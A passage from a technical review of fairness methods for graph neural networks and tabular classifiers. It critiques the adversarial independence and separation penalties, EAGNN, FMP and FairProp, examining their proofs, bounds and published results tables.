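C_task and C_disc are Rademacher complexities, which measure how closely the networks could fit random positive and negative signs. F₁, F₂ and F₃ are constants that depend on the networks and the limits on the size of their weights. The complexities generally shrink as n grows, so the bound goes to zero with enough data.

A second result concerns the loss of accuracy. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the penalty raises the population task loss above that of the best unconstrained model by at most

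4C_task + 2F₂·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) + λΔ,

where Δ is the difference in L_ind between the best unconstrained model and the best penalised one. The last term does not shrink with more data, and it is large if the most accurate model depends heavily on A.

The proof of the second bound has a gap. It treats the trained model as if it had the lowest task loss on the sample, but training minimises the sum of the task loss and the penalty. Accounting for this replaces Δ with the reduction in L_ind that the trained model achieves on the sample, which can be larger than Δ.

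Both bounds describe how errors shrink with more data but give little idea of how large the errors are. For example, suppose a classifier has four layers of weights, each with a norm of at most 5, and its inputs have a norm of at most 1. With 40,000 people and δ = 0.05, the term with F₂ alone is at least 30, while a model that gives everyone a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The bounds also cover only the independence penalty and assume that training reaches the global minimum.

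On a graph, the bounds fail for a more basic reason: they require the people in the sample to be independent. The proof relies on the fact that replacing one person's record changes only one of the n terms in the average. In a two-layer graph network, replacing one node's features can change the score of every node within two steps. On Pokec, where users have about 18 neighbours on average, this could be some 300 nodes. If every replacement could affect that many scores, the square-root terms would be up to 300 times as large. Even this corrected bound would require features and sensitive values to be independent across users, but neighbours on Pokec usually share the same value of A.

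The results about the best discriminator do not need this assumption. They concern the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y for one randomly chosen node, so they still hold if that node has neighbours. But the discriminator must take one node at a time as input, because neither shuffled values nor EqGNN's dummy values cluster on the graph.

### Results with a yes-or-no attribute

Sohn and colleagues tested their penalties on three tabular datasets with a binary sensitive attribute: Adult, Law School and Credit Card. The task in Law School is to predict whether an applicant is admitted, and the task in Credit Card is to predict whether a client defaults. The sensitive attribute is white or non-white in Adult and Law School, and gender in Credit Card.

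They compared the random sampler with three other penalties. The maximal-correlation penalty is based on the strongest correlation between any transformations of Ŷ and A. Density estimation compares smoothed versions of the groups' score distributions. Neutralisation interpolates between people's hidden representations to make the representations less informative about A. For separation, they also included the conditional sampler of Romano and colleagues.

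Their main fairness measure takes the largest distance between each group's score distribution and the distribution for everyone, then adds these distances across groups. With two groups, this sum equals the largest parity gap at any cut-off on the score, so it is stricter than ΔSP. The next table gives it in percentage points for models that reach a minimum area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Method | Adult, AUC ≥ 0.85 | Credit Card, AUC ≥ 0.75 | Law School, AUC ≥ 0.80 | Law School, AUC ≥ 0.85 |
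|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 11.2 |
| Maximal correlation | 4.0 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Density estimation | 12.4 | 2.4 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| Neutralisation | 15.4 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

The random sampler comes close to independence on all three datasets at the lower accuracy requirements. It often does best, but maximal correlation does better on Law School when the minimum AUC is 0.85.

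The corresponding measure for separation is the largest gap in true positive rate at any cut-off plus the largest gap in false positive rate at any cut-off.

| Method | Adult, AUC ≥ 0.85 | Credit Card, AUC ≥ 0.75 | Law School, AUC ≥ 0.80 | Law School, AUC ≥ 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Conditional sampler | 6.6 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| Maximal correlation | 17.0 | 4.7 | 36.5 | 40.9 |
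| Density estimation | 17.2 | 5.0 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
| Neutralisation | 20.5 | 4.6 | 24.5 | 29.9 |

The two samplers are almost equal in the first three columns, as the theory predicts, because their penalties have the same optimum and counting is enough to estimate either β or P(A|Y). The difference in the last column must therefore come from the training process or the choice of models. The two samplers clearly beat the other methods on Adult and Law School, while all five do about equally well on Credit Card.

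The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison between methods because Sohn and colleagues used the same data to choose the models and to report their results. They trained each method on 80% of the data, five times for each of five penalty weights, and evaluated it on the other 20% after every 100 training steps. Sohn and colleagues do not mention a separate test set. From each run they kept the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model in the run beats on both accuracy and fairness. The tables show the average of the five smallest gaps among the frontier models with a high enough AUC.

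Choosing the smallest measured gaps favours models whose gaps happened to look small on the validation data. Suppose 100 saved models all had a true parity gap of 2 points, and each gap was measured on the validation set with an independent error of about 1 point. The five smallest measurements would average about a quarter of a point. The actual underestimate is probably smaller because the models in each run share one validation set, so their errors are correlated.

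On Credit Card, results can depend heavily on the cut-off. Sohn and colleagues also compared the groups' true and false positive rates at a single cut-off for each model, which they chose on the validation data too. The relative differences there added up to 0.3% or less for every method except neutralisation, but the largest gaps at any cut-off still added up to 4 to 5 points.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect, because the largest gap over all cut-offs is never zero in a finite sample. If the smaller group had 200 people with Y = 1 in the validation set, a predictor that satisfied separation exactly would typically still show a largest true positive rate gap of about 6 points. Some of the remaining gaps in the table could therefore be noise.

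Saving many versions of a model is still sensible. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is unstable and recommend choosing a saved model with the desired trade-off. Anyone who does this needs fresh data to measure the chosen model's fairness.

### Continuous and mixed attributes

The random sampler should be most useful when A combines different kinds of attributes, which makes P(A|Y) hard to estimate. Sohn and colleagues tested this with race and age on Adult, and with gender and age on Credit Card and ACSEmployment. The task in ACSEmployment is to predict whether someone has a job from 2018 Californian census records. For age, they compared the scores of everyone up to a given age with the scores of all people with the same label, and averaged the largest distances over a range of ages. The next table gives the separation results in percentage points, again summed over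 the two labels.

| Method | Adult, race | Adult, age | Credit Card, gender | Credit Card, age | ACSEmployment, gender | ACSEmployment, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | 9.8 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Conditional sampler | 17.7 | 9.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| Maximal correlation | 16.0 | 20.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Neutralisation | 15.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 20.5 |

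The minimum AUC is 0.80 for Adult and 0.75 for the other two datasets. The random sampler has the smallest gap in every column except age on Adult. Some of its gaps are still large, particularly for age on ACSEmployment.

The random sampler also beats the conditional sampler in five of the six columns. Sohn and colleagues attribute the conditional sampler's worse results to the difficulty of training the generative adversarial network they used to draw combinations of attributes from P(A|Y). But all three tasks have a yes-or-no label, so they could have drawn from P(A|Y) directly, however many attributes there were, by shuffling the real combinations among people with the same label. The experiment therefore shows only that the random sampler works better than a conditional sampler with a poor generator, not that ignoring the label is better than using it.

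The generator also slowed training. Including the time to train the generator, the first 1,000 steps on Adult took 1.45 minutes with the conditional sampler and 0.80 minutes with the random sampler, which first had to train a network for β. Shuffling within labels would have avoided both problems.

The independence penalty needs no weights and handled mixed attributes well. On Adult, the largest parity gap between racial groups at any cut-off was 1.9 points, compared with 6.2 for maximal correlation and 12.7 for neutralisation. On ACSEmployment, the random sampler did best for age but slightly worse than the other two for gender.

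Sohn and colleagues then applied the separation penalty to a hidden layer instead of the scores, to obtain a fair representation h. The trade-offs were similar to those of the other methods or slightly better. Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, have since proposed a kernel-based criterion for fair representations that also covers independence and separation.

Shuffling within labels stops working when Y is continuous, because hardly any two people have the same value. β should help most in this case. Sohn and colleagues tested one such task, predicting a community's violent crime rate with the share of black residents as A. Their distance measure for separation was 0.060 for the random sampler, 0.062 for the conditional sampler and 0.069 for maximal correlation, so the choice of sampler made almost no difference with a single sensitive attribute.

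The measure is questionable for this task because it compares communities whose crime rate lies below some cut-off, and the crime rate can still vary with A within that group. A perfect predictor satisfies separation, but its score distribution would then differ across values of A, so its distance would not be zero.

The problem is harder with several sensitive attributes. *FairICP* (Lai and Guan, 2024) used the same crime data with 100 random splits into training and test sets. It compared the conditional sampler with its own method, which shuffles A with probabilities that depend on P(Y|A), using penalty weights that left similar violations of separation. With one race variable, the prediction losses were 0.402 for the conditional sampler and 0.386 for the FairICP method. With all the race variables, the losses were 0.621 and 0.418, compared with 0.340 for a model without a penalty.

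This supports the concern about estimating P(A|Y) when Y is continuous and A has several parts. The random sampler also avoids this estimation, but Lai and Guan did not include it in their comparison, and Sohn and colleagues tested a continuous Y with only one sensitive attribute.

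## EAGNN: independence and separation penalties together on a graph

Zhang and colleagues built EAGNN, short for Equity-Aware GNN, by adding Sohn and colleagues' two random-sampler penalties to a graph learner. A graph network computes h for each node, a small perceptron turns h into a score Ŷ, and training minimises

L = L_C + α·L_suff + β·L_in + γ·L_se.

L_C is the cross-entropy on the labels, L_in penalises violations of independence, L_se penalises violations of separation, and L_suff gives some nodes extra weight. EAGNN targets both independence and separation, so the base-rate conflict applies to it.

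### How averaging concentrates a group's representations

Zhang and colleagues motivate the penalties with a theorem about one GCN layer that averages over neighbours. They assume that features are independent across nodes, that no feature exceeds B in absolute value, and that a neighbour's features depend only on the neighbour's group. With two groups, a node in group s then has the expected representation

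E[h] = W(q_s·μ_s + (1 − q_s)·μ_other),

where μ_s and μ_other are the groups' mean features, q_s is the expected share of neighbours from the node's own group, and W is the layer's weight matrix. For a node with d neighbours and l features,

P(‖h − E[h]‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2l · exp(−d·t² / (2ρ²B²l)),

where ρ is the most that W can stretch a vector. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, to each feature. It then adds up the l failure probabilities and multiplies the distance by ρ.

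The bound is loose on the graphs used in the experiments. With B = ρ = 1, the bound for an average node in Credit, which has 13 features and 96 neighbours, falls below 1 only for distances above 0.94. For an average node in German, with 27 features and 44 neighbours, the distance must exceed 2.2.

Concentration is also not unfair in itself, because both groups would concentrate around the same point if half of every node's neighbours came from each group. The distance between the two groups' expected representations is proportional to q₀ + q₁ − 1, the share of the original difference in means that remains after averaging. If both groups have the same average number of neighbours, the published homophily figures imply that this share is about 75% on Credit, 55% on German and 7% on Bail. *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-aware Group Fairness* (2023) contains a related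 theorem, in which the correlation between h and A grows with the imbalance between within-group and between-group links and is zero when they balance.

The figure for German is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that 81% of its edges connect people of the same gender, but *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) reports 52% (22,992 of 44,484) for what appears to be the same graph with each edge counted twice. Both papers report 54% for Bail. If the lower figure for German is right, the graph has slightly fewer same-gender edges than expected by chance, and homophily cannot explain the bias there.

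The assumption about neighbours' features also fits these graphs poorly. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues linked two people if their similarity reached 80% of the maximum on German, 70% on Credit or 60% on Bail. A person's neighbours therefore resemble that person rather than a random member of the group, so h can vary more within a group than the theorem implies.

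### The "sufficiency" loss

The extra weight goes to nodes with a close counterpart in the other group:

L_suff = E[½(Ŷ − Y)² · M],

where M is 1 if some node with a different A has features more similar than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The idea is to make the model learn from people who differ in A but little else.

Zhang and colleagues print this loss with a minus sign, which would reward errors on the selected nodes. The sign is probably a misprint, but the reported accuracy cannot confirm this, because the cross-entropy would outweigh the reward for errors at the weights they used (α = 0.15 on Credit and German, 0.35 on Bail). Their cross-entropy formula also has a sign error. As printed, it would reward a "yes" for every node with Y = 0, but the good results on Bail rule out that they trained with this version.

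L_suff does not enforce the fairness criterion of sufficiency. As Sohn and colleagues define it, sufficiency requires Y to be independent of A among people with the same score, so that people with a given score have the same chance of a positive label in every group. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical features, but 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan. Everyone has a counterpart in the other group, so L_suff is the ordinary squared error. If the model does not receive A, this error is lowest when everyone scores 45%. People with that score then have a 60% chance of repayment in one group and a 30% chance in the other, which violates sufficiency.

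A penalty for true sufficiency would also make EAGNN's targets harder to satisfy together. If Ŷ is independent of A, and Y is independent of A given Ŷ, then Y must be independent of A. So when base rates differ between groups, no predictor can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. In that case, a constant predictor satisfies independence and separation but not sufficiency.

### Where the random sensitive values go

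L_in has the same formula as the independence penalty of Sohn and colleagues. L_se is their separation penalty, with the weight β renamed ε, plus a term R_ε. R_ε is the objective of the small network that estimates ε. It does not depend on the graph network's predictions, so it contributes no gradient to that network.

The dummy values enter training as follows.

1. The graph network computes h and Ŷ from the original features and edges.
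2. Each node receives a random value A′.
3. The discriminators take Ŷ with either A or A′, together with Y in the case of separation, and learn to tell the real combinations from the random ones.
4. The graph network and classifier adjust their weights to lower L. The gradient passes from the discriminators back through Ŷ to h.

A′ is never a node feature, and message passing never carries it to a neighbour. It affects the graph network only through the gradient in the last step, and prediction does not need it. Zhang and colleagues use this to distinguish EAGNN from methods that augment the data.

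The discriminators are perceptrons that process one node at a time, so they cannot use the clustering of real sensitive values on the graph, unlike a discriminator with message passing such as EqGNN's.

Zhang and colleagues generate A′ randomly but don't say how. Their proofs assume that it has the same distribution as A. Shuffling A would ensure this, but a coin toss would give a very different distribution on Credit, where 91% of people belong to one age group. Even then, L_in would still be lowest under independence, for the same reason that a wrong weight still favours separation.

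The penalties constrain the predictions Ŷ, not the representations h. Zhang and colleagues aim for representations that are "not easily associated with a specific group", but a classifier can satisfy both penalties by ignoring information about A that h still contains. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether a new classifier could recover A from h.

### The flaw in the separation proof

The independence proof is sound. As in Sohn and colleagues' version, L_in with an optimal discriminator is lowest exactly when Ŷ is independent of A. The main text misstates the theorem by giving this condition as the formula for the optimal discriminator, but the appendix derives the right formula.

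For separation, the main text gives the penalty, leaving R_ε aside, as

2 · JSD(P(Ŷ, Y, A), P(Ŷ, Y)P(A)) − log 4

and concludes that separation holds when the divergence is zero. The divergence is zero only if A is independent of Ŷ and Y jointly, which makes A independent of Y. That is a property of the data, and no model can change it. In Bail, the base rates are 41% and 34%, so even a perfect predictor, which satisfies separation, would have a divergence of about 0.0007. A constant predictor would have the same value.

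With the correct weight ε, the second distribution should be P(Ŷ | Y)P(A, Y), which removes the dependence between Ŷ and A within each label but keeps the dependence between A and Y. The divergence is then zero exactly when separation holds, whatever the base rates. The appendix correctly derives the best discriminator for the weighted penalty and goes no further, so the error is only in the step from the discriminator to the divergence.

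The penalty therefore still favours separation. This holds even for the divergence as printed, which is what the penalty would measure with ε = 1 for everyone. A wrong weight raises the minimum value above zero, but the minimum still occurs at separation.

The larger problem is the claim that EAGNN achieves both independence and separation. Zhang and colleagues write that the constraints "complement each other", but when the label is binary and base rates differ between groups, only an uninformative predictor can minimise both penalties, so any useful EAGNN has to trade one off against the other.

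They found that EAGNN tended to be fairest when β and γ were equal, which they interpret as equal respect for the two principles. But when a model is accurate, equal weights favor separation. For small violations, each penalty grows with the square of the gap divided by a variance, p(1 − p), where p is the relevant rate of positive predictions. An accurate model's rates within each label are close to 0 or 1, so this variance is small and the separation penalty grows faster than the independence penalty for the same gap. For a model as accurate as EAGNN on Bail, a rough calculation on yes-or-no predictions suggests that equal weights would leave almost three quarters of the parity gap that separation implies, or about 4 points.

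### Results on Credit, German and Bail

Zhang and colleagues compared EAGNN with three ordinary graph networks and six fair learners. All the fair learners used the same encoder, SAGE, which samples and aggregates neighbours. SAGE without a penalty is therefore the natural baseline. The strongest competitor is FairGB, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*. It changes the training data by mixing pairs of nodes into synthetic ones, and it reweights the groups. FairMILE is a multi-level method for learning fair representations.

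Accuracy and F1 are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | SAGE | 74.20 ± 0.60 | 82.45 ± 0.52 | 16.35 ± 2.36 | 14.12 ± 2.64 |
| | FairGNN | 75.44 ± 3.28 | 81.35 ± 1.83 | 10.46 ± 5.69 | 9.47 ± 6.10 |
| | FairMILE | 80.18 ± 0.27 | 87.16 ± 0.17 | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| | FairGB | 80.44 ± 0.12 | 88.35 ± 0.09 | 1.29 ± 0.54 | 0.75 ± 0.37 |
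| | EAGNN | 79.02 ± 0.24 | 87.96 ± 0.12 | 0.41 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |
| German | SAGE | 71.63 ± 1.35 | 81.08 ± 1.04 | 14.33 ± 5.11 | 12.53 ± 7.56 |
| | FairGNN | 70.83 ± 1.66 | 79.57 ± 2.61 | 6.21 ± 2.34 | 5.36 ± 2.07 |
| | FairMILE | 70.08 ± 1.48 | 80.87 ± 0.94 | 1.40 ± 0.99 | 0.78 ± 0.61 |
| | FairGB | 70.88 ± 0.85 | 82.38 ± 0.34 | 3.94 ± 4.30 | 1.74 ± 2.57 |
| | EAGNN | 70.08 ± 0.16 | 82.38 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.09 | 0.17 ± 0.34 |
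| Bail | SAGE | 87.44 ± 1.34 | 81.57 ± 1.19 | 8.14 ± 1.08 | 7.43 ± 1.75 |
| | FairGNN | 83.56 ± 2.70 | 78.37 ± 1.99 | 6.88 ± 1.41 | 5.77 ± 1.48 |
| | FairMILE | 87.48 ± 0.28 | 82.52 ± 0.50 | 3.17 ± 0.21 | 1.72 ± 0.56 |
| | FairGB | 92.80 ± 0.86 | 90.77 ± 0.92 | 1.31 ± 1.41 | 1.28 ± 0.77 |
| | EAGNN | 89.76 ± 0.70 | 86.51 ± 0.57 | 0.74 ± 0.54 | 0.55 ± 0.34 |

EAGNN has the smallest gaps on every dataset, with accuracy close to or above that of SAGE. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of runs. They write that EAGNN applies directly to continuous sensitive attributes, but all three tests use a binary attribute.

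The full comparison contains at least one error. It lists EDITS, a method that debiases the input graph, with an accuracy of 83.73% and an F1 score of 76.93% on Credit. Because 78% of the labels are positive, a model with that accuracy must have an F1 score of at least 88%. The two figures may have been swapped.

### EAGNN and the constant predictor

Positive labels make up 70% of German and 78% of Credit, based on the group sizes in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* and the base rates from Qian and colleagues' counts. A classifier that predicts the positive label for everyone therefore has an accuracy of 70.0% and an F1 of 82.35% on German, with fairness gaps of zero. EAGNN's accuracy and F1 are almost the same, at 70.08% and 82.38%.

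EAGNN's German results are consistent with a model that predicts the same label for everyone in most runs. A test set containing a quarter of the graph, a common size, would have 250 people, 175 of them with positive labels. If the model predicted positive labels for everyone in four runs out of five, and in the fifth predicted negative labels for three people, two of them correctly, the mean accuracy would be 70.08 ± 0.16 and the mean F1 82.38 ± 0.04, exactly matching the published figures. ΔEO would also match, at 0.17 ± 0.34, if the person wrongly given a negative label belonged to a group with about 118 positive labels. Other patterns of predictions might fit too, but any model with this accuracy and F1 must predict positive labels for nearly everyone.

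EAGNN learns only a little on Credit. Its accuracy is 79.02% and its F1 is 87.96%, compared with about 78% and about 87.6% for the constant predictor.

Accuracy and F1 together determine the share of people with Y = 0 that a model identifies correctly. The next table gives this share, calculated from the published averages. People with Y = 0 are bad credit risks in the German dataset and clients who default in the Credit dataset.

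| Method | German | Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EAGNN | 0.5% | 11% | 91% |
| FairGB | 9% | 29% | 92% |
| FairMILE | 23% | 59% | 93% |
| SAGE | 36% | 62% | 95% |

A lender who used EAGNN would catch about one bad risk in 200 on German and one defaulter in nine on Credit. FairMILE catches more than half of the defaulters on Credit, and its gaps are only about 0.8 and 0.4 points larger than EAGNN's. F1 does not reflect this difference because it ignores correct "no" predictions, so predicting "yes" for everyone gives a high score when most labels are positive.

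The same effect may explain a result that puzzled Zhang and colleagues. GIN, an ordinary graph network without a fairness penalty, had a ΔSP of 5.1 points on Credit and 6.7 on German, far below the 12.9 and 20.4 points of a GCN. They suggest that the way GIN aggregates neighbours does not capture group differences. But on both graphs, GIN also identified fewer people with Y = 0 than the GCN, which leaves less room for a gap between groups.

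EAGNN's near-zero gaps on German are therefore no evidence that the penalties can make a useful model fair. The evidence from Credit is weak because the model's predictions contain so little information about Y that independence and separation hardly conflict. The model's true positive rate is only about 9 points above its false positive rate, so with base rates 5 points apart, satisfying separation would leave a parity gap of less than half a point.

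### The false positive rates on Bail

Bail is a proper test because EAGNN's accuracy of 89.76% is well above what a constant prediction can achieve. About 37.5% of the labels are positive, so the best constant predictor is 62.5% accurate. EAGNN is also 2.3 points more accurate than SAGE, and its parity gap is 0.74 points, compared with 8.14 for SAGE. FairGB is 3 points more accurate than EAGNN. Its gaps are slightly larger, but the differences are within the reported variation.

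Independence and separation conflict on this graph. EAGNN's accuracy and F1 imply a true positive rate of about 88% and a false positive rate of about 9%, a difference of 0.79. The racial groups' base rates are 41% and 34%, a difference of 7 points. If the true and false positive rates were equal across groups, the parity gap would therefore be 0.79 × 7 ≈ 5.5 points. The reported gap is far smaller, so separation must fail. The true positive rates differ by only 0.55 points (ΔEO), so the failure must be mainly in the false positive rates.

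The next table shows the size of the violation for 1,000 people in each group, assuming that ΔSP and ΔEO are both exactly zero.

| Base rate | People with Y = 1 | Correct "yes" | All "yes" | Wrong "yes" | People with Y = 0 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 410 | 359 | 384 | 25 | 590 | 4% |
| 34% | 340 | 298 | 384 | 86 | 660 | 13% |

With the same true positive rate, the second group has 61 fewer correct "yes" predictions. To reach the same overall rate of "yes", the model has to make 61 more incorrect "yes" predictions in that group. If the test set has roughly the same base rates as the whole graph, the false positive rates differ by 7 to 10 points, allowing for the small gaps that Zhang and colleagues report.

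On Bail, EAGNN therefore comes close to independence and to equal true positive rates, but it probably misses separation by several points. FairGB's figures imply a similar violation. The usual metrics don't show either violation. Li and colleagues write that equalised odds requires equal true and false positive rates, but their formula compares only the true positive rates. Zhang and colleagues also report no false positive rates, so the violation has to be inferred.

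### Removing one loss at a time

Zhang and colleagues also trained EAGNN without each of the three added losses.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Without L_suff | 71.94 ± 5.22 | 2.00 ± 1.18 | 0.76 ± 0.49 |
| | Without L_in | 77.27 ± 0.56 | 1.36 ± 1.43 | 0.76 ± 0.80 |
| | Without L_se | 75.21 ± 2.58 | 1.39 ± 1.12 | 0.81 ± 0.60 |
| | Full EAGNN | 79.02 ± 0.24 | 0.41 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |
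| German | Without L_suff | 70.48 ± 0.59 | 2.80 ± 3.43 | 1.32 ± 2.49 |
| | Without L_in | 70.00 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.66 | 0.74 ± 0.90 |
| | Without L_se | 69.92 ± 0.16 | 1.23 ± 0.77 | 1.64 ± 1.06 |
| | Full EAGNN | 70.08 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.09 | 0.17 ± 0.34 |
| Bail | Without L_suff | 86.67 ± 0.52 | 0.81 ± 0.55 | 0.63 ± 0.19 |
| | Without L_in | 87.02 ± 0.51 | 1.04 ± 0.36 | 1.77 ± 0.69 |
| | Without L_se | 86.06 ± 1.53 | 0.79 ± 0.30 | 0.65 ± 0.52 |
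| | Full EAGNN | 89.76 ± 0.70 | 0.74 ± 0.54 | 0.55 ± 0.34 |

The EAGNN paper concludes that every loss is necessary, and that L_se matters more than L_in on Credit and German because these graphs have high homophily. On Credit, removing L_se and removing L_in give results that differ by only 0.03 and 0.05 points, far less than the variation between runs, and all three reduced versions are less accurate than a constant predictor. On German, the parity gap mostly tracks how often the model predicts a bad risk. The four versions identify about 0.5%, 1.3%, 2.2% and 5.4% of the bad risks, and their parity gaps are 0.04, 0.42, 1.23 and 2.80 points respectively.

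On Bail, removing any one of the three losses lowers accuracy by about 3 points. This is odd for L_in and L_se, because dropping a fairness penalty leaves the model freer to fit the labels and could not raise the task loss on the training nodes if training found the best solution each time. The drop may come from tuning, for example if Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for the full model and kept them for the reduced versions.

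Removing L_se on Bail barely changes either gap, so L_in and L_suff are enough to produce the reported fairness. When L_in is removed instead, L_se is the only fairness penalty left. If L_se enforced separation at that model's accuracy, the parity gap would be about 5 points. The reported gap is 1.04 points, which implies that false positive rates differ by at least 5 points between groups. This version also has the highest ΔEO of the four, although a separation penalty should reduce ΔEO.

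The separation penalty therefore seems to have acted more like an independence penalty, possibly because its discriminator was weak. A discriminator that makes little use of Y mainly compares the groups' overall score distributions, as the one in L_in does. Differences between the published formulas and the code could have the same effect.

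## FMP and FairProp: fairness built into message passing

FMP and FairProp train on the ordinary task loss and add a step to each layer of the graph network that pulls the groups' outputs together, whereas EAGNN and the other methods covered so far change only the training loss. Both target independence. They leave the features, edges and labels unchanged, but the added step uses every node's sensitive attribute during both training and prediction.

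### Propagation as gradient descent

Both methods start from the propagation rule of APPNP, a graph network that separates feature processing from message passing. A perceptron first turns each node's features into an initial vector without using the edges. Several propagation steps, which have no weights to train, then mix these vectors along the edges. If the rows of H are the nodes' current vectors and the rows of H⁽⁰⁾ are the initial ones, each step is

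H ← (1 − γ)SH + γH⁽⁰⁾.

Multiplying by S replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the initial vector is added back at each step.

The same rule comes out of gradient descent on a smoothing objective,

f(H) = (γ/2)‖H − H⁽⁰⁾‖² + ((1 − γ)/2) Σ ‖h_u/√d_u − h_v/√d_v‖²,

where the sum runs over the edges and d_v is the number of neighbours of v, counting v itself. The first term keeps each node near its initial vector, and the second makes connected nodes similar. The gradient is H − (1 − γ)SH − γH⁽⁰⁾, so subtracting it from H gives exactly the APPNP step. A GCN's aggregation is a single step on the edge term alone. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Graph Neural Networks from Graph Signal Denoising Perspectives*, describe graph networks more generally as implicit solvers of denoising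 problems like this one.

On this view, a designer could make the layers fair by adding a fairness term or constraint to f and using the steps that solve the new problem as the layers.

### FMP's parity penalty

Jiang and colleagues first proposed FMP, short for fair message passing, in 2022. The version they published in 2024 minimises

(λ_s/2) Σ ‖h_u/√d_u − h_v/√d_v‖² + ½‖H − H⁽⁰⁾‖² + λ_f Σ_j |g_j|.

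Here h contains one score per class, which a softmax turns into a probability. For each class j, g_j is the difference between the two groups' mean probabilities. The last term is therefore a parity penalty on probabilities, not on thresholded predictions.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, which makes plain gradient descent awkward. FMP avoids this by writing λ_f|g_j| as the maximum of u_j·g_j over all u_j between −λ_f and λ_f. The variable u_j acts as an adjustable weight on the gap. Each layer then has five steps.

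1. Mix the scores along the edges, as in APPNP.
2. Shift the mixed scores to reduce the gap, using the current u.
3. Add the remaining gap, times a step size, to u.
4. Cut u back to the range from −λ_f to λ_f.
5. Return to the mixed scores from step 1 and shift them with the new u.

With two classes, the shift for a node with probability p of the positive class, in a group of n_k nodes, is proportional to p(1 − p)/n_k. The two groups move in opposite directions, and nodes near 50% move most. Jiang and colleagues present this visible shift as a gain in transparency. An auditor can compare a node's scores before and after the shift to see how the sensitive attribute changed them. For a model trained with a fairness penalty, the auditor needs a second model trained without the penalty for comparison.

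Their results on Dai and Wang's three graphs, averaged over five runs, include the following.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Perceptron | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 2.2 ± 1.0 |
| | APPNP | 66.9 ± 1.5 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |
| | FMP | 70.5 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.7 ± 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | Perceptron | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 3.4 ± 2.4 |
| | APPNP | 69.8 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 2.4 |
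| | FMP | 72.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.9 |
| NBA | Perceptron | 65.6 ± 1.6 | 22.4 ± 1.9 | 18.0 ± 3.5 |
| | APPNP | 63.8 ± 1.2 | 26.5 ± 3.3 | 20.0 ± 4.6 |
| | FMP | 73.3 ± 1.9 | 18.9 ± 2.3 | 13.3 ± 5.9 |

FMP comes close to independence on the Pokec graphs, but it is no more accurate there than a perceptron that ignores the edges. It leaves a parity gap of 19 points on NBA.

The penalty as printed also seems too weak to have produced the gains on Pokec. The first two terms of the objective are sums over tens of thousands of nodes, while the gap is one number per class. Because FMP cuts u off at λ_f, a layer's shift can change a class score by at most γλ_f/(2n_k). The largest λ_f in the main experiments is 100, and the smaller group in Pokec-z has roughly 24,000 users, so the limit is about 0.002, which would move a probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The code may scale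 the penalty differently, or the gains may come from the choice of λ_s. Jiang and colleagues found that both accuracy and ΔSP are extremely sensitive to λ_s.

Kariotakis and Konar object that the softmax makes the fairness term non-convex, so FMP's layers are not guaranteed to approach the minimum of its objective.

They also call FMP the only earlier method that puts the sensitive attribute into the aggregation step, but they overlook GMMD, the method of *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*. GMMD adds maximum mean discrepancy to the smoothing objective. This distance compares all pairs of nodes with a similarity function, and if that function is suitable, the distance is zero only when the two groups' representations have the same distribution. The resulting layer adds the vectors of similar nodes in the other group to each node's vector and subtracts those of similar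 nodes in its own group. On Bail, a simplified version cut a GCN's ΔSP from 7.4 to 1.7 points and raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.6%, while FMP left a gap of 6.9 points in the same test. The result on Credit is less convincing because GMMD's accuracy of 78.1% and F1 of 87.6% are about what a constant predictor achieves there.

### FairProp's projection

FairProp, Kariotakis and Konar's own method, replaces FMP's penalty with a constraint, and minimises the smoothing objective f(H) over only those H in which every group has the same mean vector. After each APPNP step, it moves H to the nearest matrix that satisfies the constraint. This projection has a simple formula. For a node v in group k,

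h_v ← h_v + h̄ − h̄_k,

where h̄ is the mean over all nodes and h̄_k is the mean over the node's group.

The third column below shows the values from the earlier example of five borrowers after one step of plain averaging. Their overall mean is 4.05 and the group means are 3.08 and 5.5, so the projection adds 0.97 to each value in the first group and subtracts 1.45 from each value in the second.

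| Borrower | A | After averaging | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.97 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.25 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.55 |
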